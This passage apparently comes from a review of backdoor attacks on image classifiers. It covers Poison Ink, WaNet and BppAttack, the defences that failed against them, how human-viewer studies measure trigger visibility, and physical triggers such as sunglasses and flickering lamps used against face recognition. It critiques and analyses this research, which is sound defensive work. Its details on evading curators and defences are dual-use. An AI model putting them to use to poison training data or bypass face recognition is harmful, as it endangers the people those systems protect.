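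Wu and colleagues found a similar relationship in their own experiments with blended patterns. The model's loss on poisoned images fell faster when the pattern was stronger or the poisoning rate higher, and the model was less likely to forget images it had already learned. They also measured how strongly the images affected the model's parameters during training. Poisoned images had a stronger effect than clean ones and moved the parameters in more similar directions, since they all had the same label. But at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, there were too few of them for their combined effect to matter much.

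Two later attacks fit the same pattern. *An Invisible Backdoor Attack Based On Semantic Feature* (2024) reports success rates above 97% once the poisoning rate exceeds 3%. *Checkerboard* (2026) describes a trigger with a strength of 16 brightness levels out of 255, compared with Poison Ink's typical change of about 2 levels on CIFAR-10. With 500 poisoned images on that dataset, the *Checkerboard* attack reached 100% success, while Poison Ink failed. The *Checkerboard* attack also used clean labels.

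Faintness alone doesn't explain the failures at 1%. The dotted mask is also faint, and it did as well with 500 poisoned images as with 5,000. The model can learn the dots, but shrinking and cropping destroy them, which lowers the mask's averages. WaNet failed at 1% even though, judging by PSNR, it changes the pixels more than the dotted mask does.

The mask adds the same dots to every image, while the changes made by WaNet and Poison Ink depend on the image. A model may need more examples to find what such changes have in common. FTrojan is harder to classify because Zhang and colleagues describe its triggers as dependent on the image, while Wu and colleagues list them as the same for every image.

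The test with ten ink colours, one for each class, also complicates the conclusion. If the usual 10% was divided equally, each colour appeared in only 500 images, which was too few for a single colour. Yet most of the ten colours worked about as well as one colour did at 10%, and clean accuracy fell only from 93.17% to 91.91%. Perhaps the model learned to detect hidden ink from all 5,000 images, and then needed fewer examples to tell the colours apart.

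The training schedule matters as well. At the 1% rate, Zhang and colleagues raised the attack success rate above 90% either by putting poisoned images into every batch (the small group of images a model learns from at each step) or by training the model on triggered images alone and then on clean ones. Both methods require control over training. So 500 images can be enough to teach the trigger, but ordinary training didn't make enough use of them.

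The exact rates are also somewhat uncertain. Zhang and colleagues report one figure per setting and don't show how much it varies between runs. Wu and colleagues note that repeated attacks often give quite different results, depending on which images the attacker happens to poison. In their tests, the choice of images mattered more at 1% than at 10%.

Raising the poisoning rate can also help the defender. Wu and colleagues tested a defence called ABL, which sets aside training images whose loss is unusually low early in training. Against one clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, it set aside 500 images, all of them clean at a 5% poisoning rate and all poisoned at 10%. Retraining the model on a small set of clean images also tended to work better at high rates. Wu and colleagues don't report these tests for Poison Ink, but the results suggest that an attack that needs more poisoned images can also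 be easier to defend against.

### Defences available in 2022

Zhang and colleagues ran ten published defences against their own backdoored models. Nine of them largely failed:

| Defence | Outcome |
|---|---|
| STRIP | Poison Ink's results looked much like a clean model's |
| Neural Cleanse | Found no infected class on CIFAR-10 and the wrong one on ImageNet |
| TABOR | Gave a clean ImageNet model a more suspicious score than the backdoored one |
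| ABS | Did not detect the backdoor on CIFAR-10 |
| TND | Did not detect the backdoor |
| ULPs | Classified the backdoored model as clean |
| Fine-pruning | Success stayed at 100% on CIFAR-10 with 90% of neurons removed, and at 92.6% on ImageNet with 50% removed |
| Februus | Success stayed at 98.84% on CIFAR-10 and 98.01% on ImageNet |
| MESA | Found only some of the infected classes when all were targets, and the backdoor survived |

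This agrees with the survey by Abbasi and colleagues, who find that many classical defences work against reusable patches but struggle with image-specific triggers.

The tenth defence, activation clustering, sorts the images in each class into two groups according to the model's internal features. On CIFAR-10, it correctly identified "airplane" as the infected class, but it flagged only 0.02% of the poisoned images, along with 98.4% of the clean ones.

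Those numbers are less reassuring for the attacker than they look. The defence flagged nearly all the clean images and almost none of the poisoned ones, so it must have separated the two almost perfectly and then flagged the wrong group. Activation clustering commonly assumes that the smaller group is the poison. If the attacker poisons 5,000 random images and labels them all "airplane", the poisoned images outnumber the roughly 4,500 clean airplanes that remain. A defender who checked a few pictures from each group could have noticed the mistake. Zhang and colleagues also point out that the method can't handle an attack that poisons every class.

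The Poison Ink experiments left out spectral signatures, another method for finding poisoned images, because it needs full access to the infected training data, which the paper considered impractical. That reason is strange here, since a victim who trains on an attacker's data has all of it.

They then tried to disrupt the ink directly by processing the images. The three "cut" and "mix" operations in the table remove patches, swap in patches from clean images, or blend the whole image with a clean one:

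| Processing | ImageNet, clean accuracy | ImageNet, attack success | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | CIFAR-10, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.56% | 98.48% | 92.92% | 99.92% |
| Random noise | 56.28% | 88.36% | 55.17% | 89.49% |
| Blurring | 73.84% | 90.36% | 52.53% | 40.60% |
| Cutout | 56.44% | 90.40% | 65.82% | 72.39% |
| CutMix | 47.24% | 90.62% | 61.79% | 85.11% |
| Mixup | 22.78% | 73.62% | 45.77% | 85.74% |

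Only blurring on CIFAR-10 reduced the attack success rate to below 50%, and it also lowered the model's clean accuracy by 40 points. The blur used a three-by-three-pixel window, which removes much more detail from an image 32 pixels wide than from one 224 pixels wide.

Replacing the edges with a flat colour had a similar drawback. A defender using the same edge detector as the attacker could reduce the attack success rate to 57.28%, but clean accuracy was then only 60.98%. A setting that kept clean accuracy at 90.49% left the attack success rate at 97.89%.

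Adversarial training, in which the model also learns from images altered to mislead it, raised the attack success rate by 6.49 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model learned the edges better, but say the result needs more study.

### Few tests by other researchers

Poison Ink's designers ran all of these experiments, and independent results are scarce. Wu and colleagues implemented Poison Ink as one of 20 attacks in their benchmark. They chose attacks they considered easy to implement and reproduce, so its inclusion is weak evidence that the attack can be reproduced. But their main evaluation covers only 12 attacks, and the paper gives no results for Poison Ink. The BackdoorBench project page also lists the attack but gives no success rate.

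Not all later papers on invisible triggers compare their attacks with Poison Ink. *An Invisible Backdoor Attack Based On Semantic Feature*, for example, compares its attack with BadNets, a blended pattern, SIG, WaNet and FIBA, but not with Poison Ink.

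## Tests with human viewers, 2021–2026

Similarity scores can't show whether people notice a trigger, so some attack designers have tested human viewers. They published such tests for at least five attacks between 2021 and 2026. They all report a fooling rate, the share of wrong answers, but they gave viewers different tasks. The same rate can therefore mean that viewers were purely guessing in one test and that they saw the trigger fairly well in another.

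### Three designs

Some researchers show viewers single images, half of them poisoned, and ask whether each is genuine or poisoned. A viewer who guesses will be wrong about half the time overall. The error rate on the poisoned images alone has no fixed chance level, because it depends on how readily the viewer calls images poisoned. A viewer who can't see the poison could still miss every poisoned image by calling everything genuine, or miss none by calling everything poisoned.

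In a pair test, the viewer sees a clean image next to its poisoned copy and has to pick the clean one. A viewer who guesses is wrong about 50% of the time. A viewer's general tendency to suspect images of being poisoned doesn't affect the result, because the viewer knows that exactly one of the two is poisoned.

Other researchers show viewers five images and ask which one is poisoned. Random guessing gives an error rate of 80%.

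A fooling rate of 50% in a pair test means that viewers did no better than guessing. In a group of five, the same rate means that they found the poisoned image half the time, two and a half times as often as they would by guessing. Subtracting the chance level doesn't make the rates comparable, because the tasks also differ in difficulty. Choosing between two images side by side is easier than judging one alone, even though guessing gives the same rate in both.

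### WaNet's traffic signs

Nguyen and Tran used single images to test WaNet, an attack that warps a picture slightly. They picked 25 German traffic signs at random, made a warped copy of each, and mixed the copies with the originals. They then explained to 40 people how the attack works and asked them which of the 50 images were genuine, collecting 2,000 answers.

Viewers mistook 38.6% of the warped signs for clean ones and 17.4% of the clean signs for poisoned ones, so 28.0% of all answers were wrong. If they had been guessing and had called 17.4% of all images poisoned, they would have missed 82.6% of the warped signs, more than twice as many as they did. Nguyen and Tran describe 38.6% as not far from the 50% expected from random selection, but they don't account for how rarely viewers suspected clean signs.

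The sensitivity index, or d-prime (written d′), takes both rates into account. It assumes that every image gives the viewer some impression of oddness, which varies from image to image along a bell curve. A visible trigger shifts the curve for poisoned images upwards. The viewer calls an image poisoned when the impression passes a personal cut-off. The index is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations:

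$$d'=z(\text{share of poisoned images called poisoned})-z(\text{share of clean images called poisoned})$$

The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve. It is 0 for a share of 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. A more suspicious viewer has a lower cut-off, which raises both shares but leaves d′ unchanged. If the viewer can't tell the two kinds of image apart, d′ is 0. Viewers called 61.4% of WaNet's images poisoned, so

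$$d'=z(0.614)-z(0.174)=0.29-(-0.94)=1.23$$

The viewers could clearly tell the images apart, though they made many mistakes. The same model also shows how much the design affects the fooling rate. For a trigger with a d′ of exactly 1, it predicts:

| Task | Wrong answers if the viewer guesses | Wrong answers if d′ is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge single images, with no leaning either way | 50% | 31% |
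| Pick the clean image of a pair | 50% | 24% |
| Find one poisoned image among five | 80% | 51% |

An attacker who wanted an impressive number would choose the groups of five.

Of the warped signs that WaNet's viewers caught most often, one had a circle that was not entirely round and another had a slightly curved right edge. Nguyen and Tran point out that real signs can look like this too, but that such signs are rare in the dataset. Traffic signs are probably a hard case for this attack, since people know what shape they should be. Viewers might well miss a similar warp in a picture of a dog. The images in the test also included the original of every warped sign, so an attentive viewer could have compared the two.

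### BppAttack: fewer colours

Wang, Zhai and Ma (2022), in *BppAttack*, tried to exploit a known weakness of human vision instead. The usual eight bits per colour value allow 256 levels. People are poor at noticing when an image has fewer levels than that, so the attack keeps only five bits, or 32 levels, and rounds every value to the nearest one:

$$T(x)=\frac{255}{31}\;\text{round}\!\left(\frac{31\,x}{255}\right)$$

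The remaining levels are about 8.2 steps apart, so rounding moves a value by about 4 steps at most. A value of 100, for example, becomes 99.

Rounding alone produces visible flat bands with sharp borders where brightness changes gradually, as in a clear sky. BppAttack therefore adds dithering, an old printing and display technique that creates the illusion of in-between colours. The program works pixel by pixel, passing each pixel's rounding error on to neighbours it hasn't processed yet. In a flat area with a value of 100, about five pixels in six end up at 99 and the sixth at 107, so the average is still 100 and the eye blends them from a normal distance.

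Dithering makes the picture look better but lowers its PSNR, because some pixels change by 7 steps instead of 1.

The evidence Wang and colleagues cite for the weakness includes a relevant review of models of human vision and a paper on ultraviolet receptors in rodents' eyes, which seems less relevant. Their own test with viewers is more useful.

The attack changes each image so little that a classifier has trouble learning the change, and Wang and colleagues therefore had to design a special training method. The attack success rate dropped when they used seven bits instead of five. The attack assumes that the attacker controls training, so no curator would see the poisoned images, and the viewers stand in for someone who sees inputs to the finished model.

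Wang and colleagues repeated the WaNet test with the same design: 25 randomly chosen traffic signs, their triggered copies, and 40 people who had learned how the attacks work. Both groups also tested four older triggers. The values of d′ in this table follow from the published rates:

| Trigger | Nguyen and Tran: poisoned images passed | Clean images suspected | d′ | Wang and colleagues: poisoned images passed | Clean images suspected | d′ |
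|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 8.7% | 6.1% | 2.9 | 4.2% | 5.9% | 3.3 |
| Blended pattern | 1.4% | 10.1% | 3.5 | 2.3% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| SIG stripes | 2.7% | 2.6% | 3.9 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 4.0 |
| Refool reflection | 2.3% | 13.1% | 3.1 | 5.2% | 14.5% | 2.7 |
| WaNet | 38.6% | 17.4% | 1.23 | 42.0% | 21.8% | 0.98 |
| BppAttack | – | – | – | 50.7% | 48.1% | 0.03 |

Viewers did no better than chance on BppAttack. If all the answers were independent, the margin of error on its d′ would be about 0.11, so any visible difference would have to be small. Viewers easily spotted the older triggers in the same test, so they must have been paying attention.

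The two results for WaNet provide a check on that margin. If the answers were independent, two d′ values from tests of this size should usually be within about 0.17 of each other, but these differ by 0.25. Different people looked at different signs, and this seems to add more variation than the number of answers would suggest.

With Refool, viewers in both tests wrongly suspected more than 13% of the clean images, well above the figures for the patch and the stripes. Perhaps they had learned to look for reflections and found real ones.

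Wang and colleagues report that BppAttack does 1.60 times as well under human inspection as the best earlier attack, WaNet. This figure is BppAttack's overall fooling rate of 49.4% divided by WaNet's, which they print as 30.9%. But WaNet's two rates average 31.9%, which would make the ratio 1.55. The ratio isn't very informative in either case, because even a perfectly invisible trigger can't be expected to score above 50%.

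### Poison Ink's pairs

Zhang and colleagues used the pair test to measure Poison Ink's fooling rate, which was 53.33% on ImageNet and 46.67% on CIFAR-10. They selected 50 clean images from these datasets and made a poisoned copy of each with every attack they compared. Their 30 volunteers, 12 women and 18 men aged 18 to 30, all knew about backdoor attacks.

Zhang and colleagues report 1,500 answers for each attack, from 30 people who each judged 50 pairs. Every non-zero fooling rate in their tables is also a multiple of 1/60 (53.33% is 32 out of 60, and 46.67% is 28 out of 60). Around a rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 13 percentage points for 60 independent answers and 2.5 points for 1,500. Both of Poison Ink's rates are therefore within the margin of error around 50% if there were 60 answers, but just outside it if there were 1,500.

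Pair tests and single-image tests can be compared by converting their results to d′. For pairs, d′ is √2 times the z-score of the proportion of correct answers. Viewers were wrong about the dotted mask in 16.67% of the CIFAR-10 pairs, which gives a d′ of about 1.4. WaNet had a higher overall error rate, 28.0%, but its d′ in the same year's traffic-sign test was 1.2, so the two triggers were about equally visible to the people who judged them.

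The wording of the question also limits what a pair test can show. A viewer may see that two pictures differ and still not know which one is clean. Suppose a trigger made every photograph slightly warmer in colour. A viewer might notice the difference at once but have to guess which version was the original. The fooling rate would then be 50%, the same as for a trigger that nobody could see. If most viewers preferred warmer pictures, the rate could rise well above 50%.

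### A colour shift and five viewers

Something like this may have happened in a 2024 test. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) attacked networks that learn from unlabelled pictures and that other developers then use to build their own classifiers. Two of them had also worked on BppAttack, but none had worked on Poison Ink. During training, every picture undergoes random colour changes and other distortions. The network learns to ignore these, and faint triggers such as WaNet's along with them. The new attack, INACTIVE, uses a network to alter the picture's colours in a way that differs from the random changes, and uses several similarity scores to keep the alteration small.

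The viewer test used 50 ImageNet photographs and 50 triggered copies for each attack. Participants judged each image separately:

| Trigger | Poisoned images passed | Clean images suspected | All answers wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSLBKD, a visible patch | 2.4% | 7.4% | 4.9% | 3.4 |
| CTRL | 31.2% | 27.2% | 29.2% | 1.1 |
| ISSBA | 24.8% | 26.4% | 25.6% | 1.3 |
| INACTIVE | 50.6% | 48.4% | 49.5% | 0.03 |

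ISSBA's inventors called its images natural based only on their own inspection. In this test, viewers detected three-quarters of them, as the ISSBA row shows.

INACTIVE's own result is as close to guessing as BppAttack's. Yet INACTIVE also acknowledges that people can still detect subtle artefacts, such as slight colour changes, and gives examples. Both findings can be true if viewers saw a colour shift in a few of the photographs and guessed at the rest, or noticed that two versions differed without knowing which was genuine.

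The larger weakness is that only five people took part. If each judged every image, there were 250 answers on the triggered photographs, but 50.6% of 250 isn't a whole number, so the count may have been different. With 250 answers on each kind of image, the margin of error on d′ would be about 0.22, twice BppAttack's. That margin treats the answers as if they came from 250 different people, so it doesn't allow for habits that five people could easily share, such as viewing everything on a small laptop.

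The researchers briefed participants on the triggers, checked that they had understood, and asked follow-up questions when an answer looked unusual. The follow-up questions could have influenced the results, depending on how the researchers then handled the unusual answers.

### One image in five

In February 2026, *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* reported a test in which 20 participants looked at groups of five images, with 200 groups for each of three datasets. The paper's attack, InvLBA, adds triggers to AI-generated training images. Participants picked the wrong image 80.78% of the time for small CIFAR-10 photographs, 80.43% for ImageNet photographs and 79.45% for cars.

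All three rates are close to chance, so they provide no evidence that viewers could find the poisoned images. The rates are consistent with 4,000 answers per dataset, the total if 20 people each judged all 200 groups. With that many answers, the margin of error would be about 1.2 points.

However, a small margin doesn't help if the viewers weren't really looking, and there was no way to tell because this test didn't include a visible trigger. Twenty people clicking at random would have produced the same figures. The other four tests all included triggers that viewers caught nearly every time, which shows that their participants were trying.

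*Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) reports a test on text in which 34 students each saw five passages and picked the one that seemed least natural. An obvious trigger sentence was found by 33 of them. After the researchers reworded it to suit its surroundings, 15 still found it. The reworded trigger therefore fooled 56% of the students, which would be an excellent result in a test with pairs. With five choices, however, the students found it more than twice as often as they would have by guessing (44% against 20%).

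### Screens, zoom and time

None of the five groups reports the screen size, viewing distance, enlargement or time allowed in its tests. This makes it especially unclear how small pictures looked to viewers, since the 32-pixel traffic signs were presumably enlarged or replaced with larger versions.

Whether viewers can detect BppAttack could depend on how the software enlarges the images. If it turns each pixel into a solid block, the dithering becomes a pattern of separate squares that the eye no longer blends. If it smooths the picture, as many image viewers do, it averages the pattern away. A viewer who could zoom in freely might therefore do much better than one who couldn't.

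A time limit moves any result closer to what guessing would produce. A few seconds per image would be realistic for an operator watching inputs arrive, but a curator who suspects a dataset could spend minutes on a single picture.

The participants knew that there were triggers, and most had learned what to look for, which should have made them better than real inspectors at spotting one. But they had nothing at stake, as far as the descriptions show, and they lacked the professional knowledge of the pictures that might let someone who has sorted traffic signs for a year notice a bent one immediately.

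The share of poisoned images was also far higher than in a real training set. If a curator performed exactly as WaNet's viewers did on 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned, they would flag 307 poisoned images and 8,613 clean ones, so about 97% of the flagged images would be harmless. A trigger can therefore be visible by the standard of d′ and still be hard to find in practice. The curator would probably also become less suspicious after the first few hundred false alarms and miss more poisoned images.

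### Answers that are not independent

The margins of error so far assume that every answer is independent. But when 40 people judge 50 signs, their 2,000 answers aren't independent, because one person may have sharp eyes and one sign may be easy for everybody.

Even a weak link between answers matters. Take 1,000 answers on poisoned images, 25 from each of 40 people, and suppose that the correlation between two answers from the same person is only 0.05. The usual correction divides the number of answers by

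$$1+(25-1)\times 0.05=2.2$$

which leaves the equivalent of about 455 independent answers. The margin around 50% grows from 3.1 to 4.6 points. Differences between images widen it further.

An average fooling rate can also hide a few obvious poisoned images. If two of 25 poisoned signs were obvious to everyone and viewers guessed at the other 23, they would still pass 46% of the poisoned signs as clean. That is close to the 50% expected from guessing, but a curator who saw either obvious sign would know that something was wrong with the dataset. None of the five groups published a fooling rate for each image, although Nguyen and Tran showed the two signs that viewers caught most easily.

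### Why a chance result is not proof

The InvLBA paper argues that its triggers are effectively imperceptible because the fooling rate is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. But a significance test only measures how surprising the data would be if viewers were guessing, so a non-significant result does not show that they were. The test may have been too small or too careless to detect that they saw something. With 60 answers, a test will usually miss a trigger that viewers recognise 60% of the time.

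To support a claim of invisibility, researchers need to decide beforehand how large a difference they will accept, then show that the true rate lies within that limit. If the limit is five points either side of 50%, a pair test needs at least 385 independent answers, even if the observed rate is exactly 50%. BppAttack's test comes closest to this standard, with a small margin and visible triggers for comparison, but Wang and colleagues set no limit in advance.

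### A better test

Seeing a difference and spotting a fake are separate abilities, so a better study would test each one. To test whether viewers can see a difference, it could show them an original image, then the same image and its triggered copy, and ask which of the two matches the original. Viewers would no longer have to guess what a clean image should look like, so they would notice the change in the slightly warmer photographs from the earlier example.

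The study should also vary the strength of the trigger. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports a test that did this with adversarial changes, which are small alterations that make an ordinary model misclassify an image. The test recruited 330 people online. Each judged 50 images of birds, which were ten photographs in five versions: one unaltered, and four in which every colour value could change by up to 1, 2, 4 or 8 steps out of 255. Before starting, they saw a clear example and a very faint one.

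Viewers mostly missed the smallest changes, caught a majority of the images from 4 steps upwards, and caught more than 80% at 8 steps. These results give a curve of detection rates instead of a single figure, and the high rates for the most obvious changes show that viewers were paying attention. Researchers could plot a backdoor's attack success rate over the same range of strengths to see whether the attack still works at strengths that viewers can't detect, which a single fooling rate can't show.

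To match the curator's task, a test should show viewers images with their labels but without their originals. *Silent Branding Attack* (2025) partly meets these conditions. Its evaluators viewed 25 originals and 25 poisoned training images containing a hidden brand logo, one at a time, and flagged any that seemed manipulated. For comparison, the study repeated the procedure with a second set that had crudely pasted logos.

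Poisoned images should also be rare, and viewers shouldn't know how many there are. *SteganoBackdoor* (2025) describes a pilot of this kind with text. Six doctoral students who had read the paper searched 100 film review snippets with no time limit, without knowing whether any were poisoned. Two of them found the one poisoned snippet. *SteganoBackdoor* draws no conclusion from so few people and notes that even one poisoned snippet in 100 is unrealistically common.

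You and Lowd (2025), in *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison*, ran a more careful study, also on text. They hired seven students from outside the project at $18 an hour and gave them practice examples with explanations. The students first labelled texts and rated how closely reworded versions matched the originals, partly to learn what poison looks like. The students then searched for poison on pages that mixed ten poisoned texts from ten different attacks with ten clean ones.

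You and Lowd compared the share of poisoned texts that the students missed with the share of clean texts that they accepted. If the two shares are equal, the students can't tell poisoned texts from clean ones, which corresponds to a d′ of 0. The students missed between 22% and 94% of the poisoned texts, depending on the attack. They most often caught the attack that inserted a fixed, out-of-place sentence, yet it scored best on two automatic measures of similarity because it left the rest of the text unchanged. An image with a small bright patch can score misleadingly well for the same reason.

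An image study of this kind would need to state the screen and viewing distance and include one round at normal size and another in which viewers can zoom. Many people should judge a few images each, drawn from a large pool, so that one sharp-eyed viewer or one badly hidden trigger doesn't determine the result. The researchers should publish viewers' answers for every image, because the attack fails if a curator catches even one poisoned image.

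## Triggers in front of the camera

Most of the triggers described so far exist only in image files. The attacker edits a file and passes it straight to the model, as Poison Ink also assumes. An attacker who wants to get past a door camera or mislead a car can't edit the file, so the trigger has to be in the scene, and the camera has to capture enough of it for it to work.

### What a camera does to a faint change

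Poison Ink typically changes a photograph by about 2 brightness levels. If an attacker prints such an image and holds it up to a camera, the printer reproduces the colours imprecisely and the lighting changes them again. Dim light that turns a pixel of 150 into one of 135 changes it by more than seven times the size of the trigger. If the dimming is uniform, it does little harm, because a difference of 2 levels between neighbouring pixels only shrinks to 1.8. Glare, shadows and the sensor's random noise do more harm because they are uneven, and any of them can easily exceed 2 levels.

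Distance and lens blur average fine details together. If a sign 60 cm wide is 30 pixels wide in the photograph, each pixel covers a patch 2 cm across, and any finer pattern disappears.

The camera then usually saves the picture as a JPEG. This format divides the picture into blocks of eight by eight pixels, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a step size. The steps are generally larger for finer patterns, which people notice less. A checkerboard that makes alternate pixels 2 levels lighter and 2 levels darker has its strongest component in the finest pattern, with a strength of about 13. The example settings in the JPEG standard round that strength to a multiple of 99, so in an otherwise smooth block it becomes 0 and the checkerboard vanishes. The checkerboard might survive at a higher quality setting, which uses smaller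 steps.

Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Invisible Backdoor Based on Camera Imaging*, simulated some effects of photography by flipping and rotating images and adjusting their colours. They tried this with four older attacks on their own phone photographs, using four network designs. The attack success rates were:

| Attack | Without simulated photography | With simulated photography |
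|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 99.0–99.8% | 89.0–94.4% |
| Blended pattern | 98.6–99.7% | 96.1–99.9% |
| ISSBA | 21.7–100% | 99.0–100% |
| WaNet | 60.1–99.9% | 10.3–15.0% |

WaNet's success rate was close to chance for ten classes, so the attack had practically stopped working. Guo and colleagues considered its trigger the hardest of the four to see. The triggers that survived in this comparison were the ones they could see, including ISSBA's, which is also meant to be invisible but left obvious coloured patches in its images.

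Researchers who want a trigger to work in the real world have therefore mostly used ordinary objects, which are inconspicuous rather than invisible.

### Everyday objects

In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) tested such objects on face recognition. They took 3,205 pictures of ten volunteers with a phone, indoors and outdoors. The volunteers wore no trigger in 535 of the pictures and one of seven triggers in the rest: dot stickers, sunglasses, a temporary tattoo (outlined or filled in), white tape, a bandana or clip-on earrings.

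The attacker in this study only supplies data. The researchers took photographs of the volunteers wearing one object, labelled them all with the same person's name, and added enough of them to make up a quarter of the training set. They had too few images to train a network from nothing, so they adapted three existing face-recognition networks. The attack success rates, averaged over the ten possible target people, were:

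| Object | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 100% | 98% | 96% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| White tape | 98% | 95% | 81% |
| Bandana | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| Earrings | 69% | 58% | 85% |

The earrings also lowered clean accuracy to between 63% and 92%, while it stayed at 90% or above with every other object.

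The problem was the earrings' position. When the researchers digitally placed them on the face, the attack success rate on VGG16 was 99%. Sunglasses placed off the face reached only 81%, and a bandana 72%. The networks rely on the middle of the face, so an attacker can't easily hide the trigger at the edge, where a guard might overlook it.

Wenger and colleagues blurred and compressed the test images and added random noise with a typical size of up to 60 levels, about thirty times Poison Ink's typical change. Large objects, such as sunglasses and bandanas, kept working as triggers even under some distortions that clearly lowered the model's accuracy. With some smaller objects, the attack success rate fell along with the accuracy. Abbasi and colleagues add that physical triggers are sensitive to placement and viewpoint.

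The poisoning rate is a bigger obstacle. The attack needed 15% to 25% of the training set, whereas Chen and colleagues needed less than 0.01% with digitally added patterns. In a more realistic test, the attacker supplied the photographs of only 10 of the 75 people and poisoned a quarter of those photographs. Sunglasses, the bandana and both tattoos still succeeded at least 97% of the time, but the success rate fell to 85% for the dots and 68% for the tape.

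The attacker doesn't have to photograph anyone for the training set, either. Models trained on faces with digitally pasted sunglasses or bandanas responded about as well to people wearing real ones.

These experiments measured how the models responded, not what people thought of the objects. A bandana would pass unnoticed in many places, but a strip of white tape across the face might not.

### Objects already in the pictures

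Photographing volunteers takes a lot of work. To make physical backdoors easier to study, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022, *Natural Backdoor Datasets*) searched public image collections for photographs that already contained a suitable trigger.

The method turns each collection into a graph. Each kind of object is a point, and a line connects two kinds that appear in the same photographs, weighted by how often they do. A promising trigger has many strong connections. The method then picks a group of objects that are connected to the trigger but rarely appear with one another, so that the model doesn't learn the wrong object as the trigger.

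In the Open Images dataset, jeans appear with guitars, motorcycles, umbrellas and horses. In ImageNet, chain-link fences appear with tigers, cougars and Arctic foxes, presumably because the animals were photographed in zoos. To make the poison, the researchers relabeled the photographs containing the trigger object as the target class, without changing any pixels.

Models trained on the Open Images sets with a fifth of the images poisoned had an attack success rate of 68% and a clean accuracy of 72%, compared with 79% for models without a backdoor. Without the step that separates overlapping objects, attack success fell to 63% and clean accuracy to 58%. These backdoors are much less reliable than those triggered by a bandana on a face, and they reduce accuracy more.

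The researchers also rejected triggers such as "man" and "human eye", because they could easily appear in a picture by chance and activate the backdoor. Jeans have the same drawback to a lesser degree.

### Accessories blended into the training images

An attacker can also use a real object as the trigger but make it faint in the training images, as Chen and colleagues did with sunglasses. Raj, Pal and Arora used this method in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) to create backdoored models for testing a defence. They had presented the work at a conference in 2021.

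The study used 50 accessories as triggers, including hats, bow ties, masks and fake moustaches. It blended each one into 500 training images at a ratio of 0.2 to 0.4 and added these to a dataset of about 600,000. The average attack success rate was 99.19%. The study cites Chen and colleagues for the idea that blending makes the images inconspicuous, but the change is not tiny. Even at 0.2, black sunglasses lower the brightness of skin by 36 levels, from 180 to 144.

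The defender has the model and some clean photographs, but no poisoned ones. An algorithm first searches, much as in Neural Cleanse, for a small pattern that makes the model choose a particular person. The pattern it finds doesn't look like a real object, so the defender compares it with a catalogue of accessories, finds the position and size where each fits best, and tests which ones activate the backdoor.

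The catalogue contained accessories similar but not identical to the attacker's. The correct type and colour were among the top five suggestions for 74% of the models, compared with 56% for a search that tried every item in many positions. After the researchers added 101 unrelated objects to the catalogue, the figures fell to 68% and 38%.

The method was much worse at detecting whether a model had a backdoor. It flagged 94% of the backdoored models, but also half of the clean ones. Raj and colleagues suggest that it had found accidental backdoors in the clean models. That may be true, but it doesn't help a defender who has to choose a model to trust.

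They also added every accessory digitally, so they never tested a real hat or moustache. The results with real sunglasses and bandanas suggest that many of these accessories would work as real objects.

### Photographs of a screen

WaNet's trigger is a slight warp of the image instead of an object. Nguyen and Tran displayed 50 clean and 50 warped images on a screen and photographed them with a phone. The model classified 98% of the clean images correctly and 96% of the warped ones as the target class. The 96% is 48 out of 50 images, so the true rate could be as low as about 86%.

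WaNet's trigger is a smooth, irregular warp, chosen partly because a change of camera angle doesn't produce one. Photographing a picture from an angle tilts and skews it, so a trigger based on tilt or skew would often appear in ordinary photographs.

The screen probably helped as well, by enlarging the distortion. The published example seems to be from CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide. If such an image fills 20 cm of a screen, each pixel is more than 6 mm wide, and a shift of half a pixel is about 3 mm. A phone camera can record that easily, but a person looking at the screen sees the same enlarged distortion.

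This may partly explain why WaNet did so well here and so badly in Guo and colleagues' simulation. Their simulation also flipped and rotated images, which flips and rotates the warp, and WaNet trains a model to ignore warps that differ from the chosen one.

Nguyen and Tran still had to edit a file before displaying it. The method might work on a camera that accepts a picture held up on a phone. To use it on a stop sign, the attacker would have to replace the sign with a warped one, which the experiment didn't test.

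### Light that the camera records differently

A lamp can flicker too fast for people to notice and still leave stripes in a photograph. Many phone cameras have a rolling shutter, which records the picture line by line, so some lines receive more light than others while the lamp flickers.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2020), a different group from the one behind ISSBA, built an attack on this effect in *Light Can Hack Your Face! Black-box Backdoor Attack on Face Recognition Systems*. They put the limit of human perception at around 70 flickers per second. In one setting, their lamp flickered 345 times per second and was on for 39% of each cycle. Their simulated camera started a new line every 1/75,000 of a second and exposed each line for 1/200 of a second, or about 1.7 lamp cycles. Some lines therefore receive two full flashes and others little more than one. With no other light, the darkest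 lines get about 64% as much light as the brightest, and the pattern repeats every 217 lines.

Stripes that strong are easy to see in the photograph, although nobody in the room notices the flicker. This is the reverse of Chen and colleagues' sunglasses, which were faint in the training images and obvious in person. But the stripes may not make a curator suspicious, because ordinary fluorescent lamps can cause them too.

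For the attack, someone installs the lamp where the victim registers their face. The system stores the striped photographs under the victim's correct name, and the attacker later stands under the same kind of light. In simulations with coloured stripes, retrained face-recognition models identified the attacker as the victim 86% to 89% of the time when the attacker had up to three attempts.

The physical test was much less successful. With five participants, two phones and the lamp half a metre away, the success rate ranged from 10% to 40%. In one set-up it was 20% at one metre, and the attack failed at one and a half metres. The systems also weren't trained on the striped photographs. They compared a new face with a stored one, so they may have matched two striped pictures because the pictures looked alike, without any backdoor in the model.

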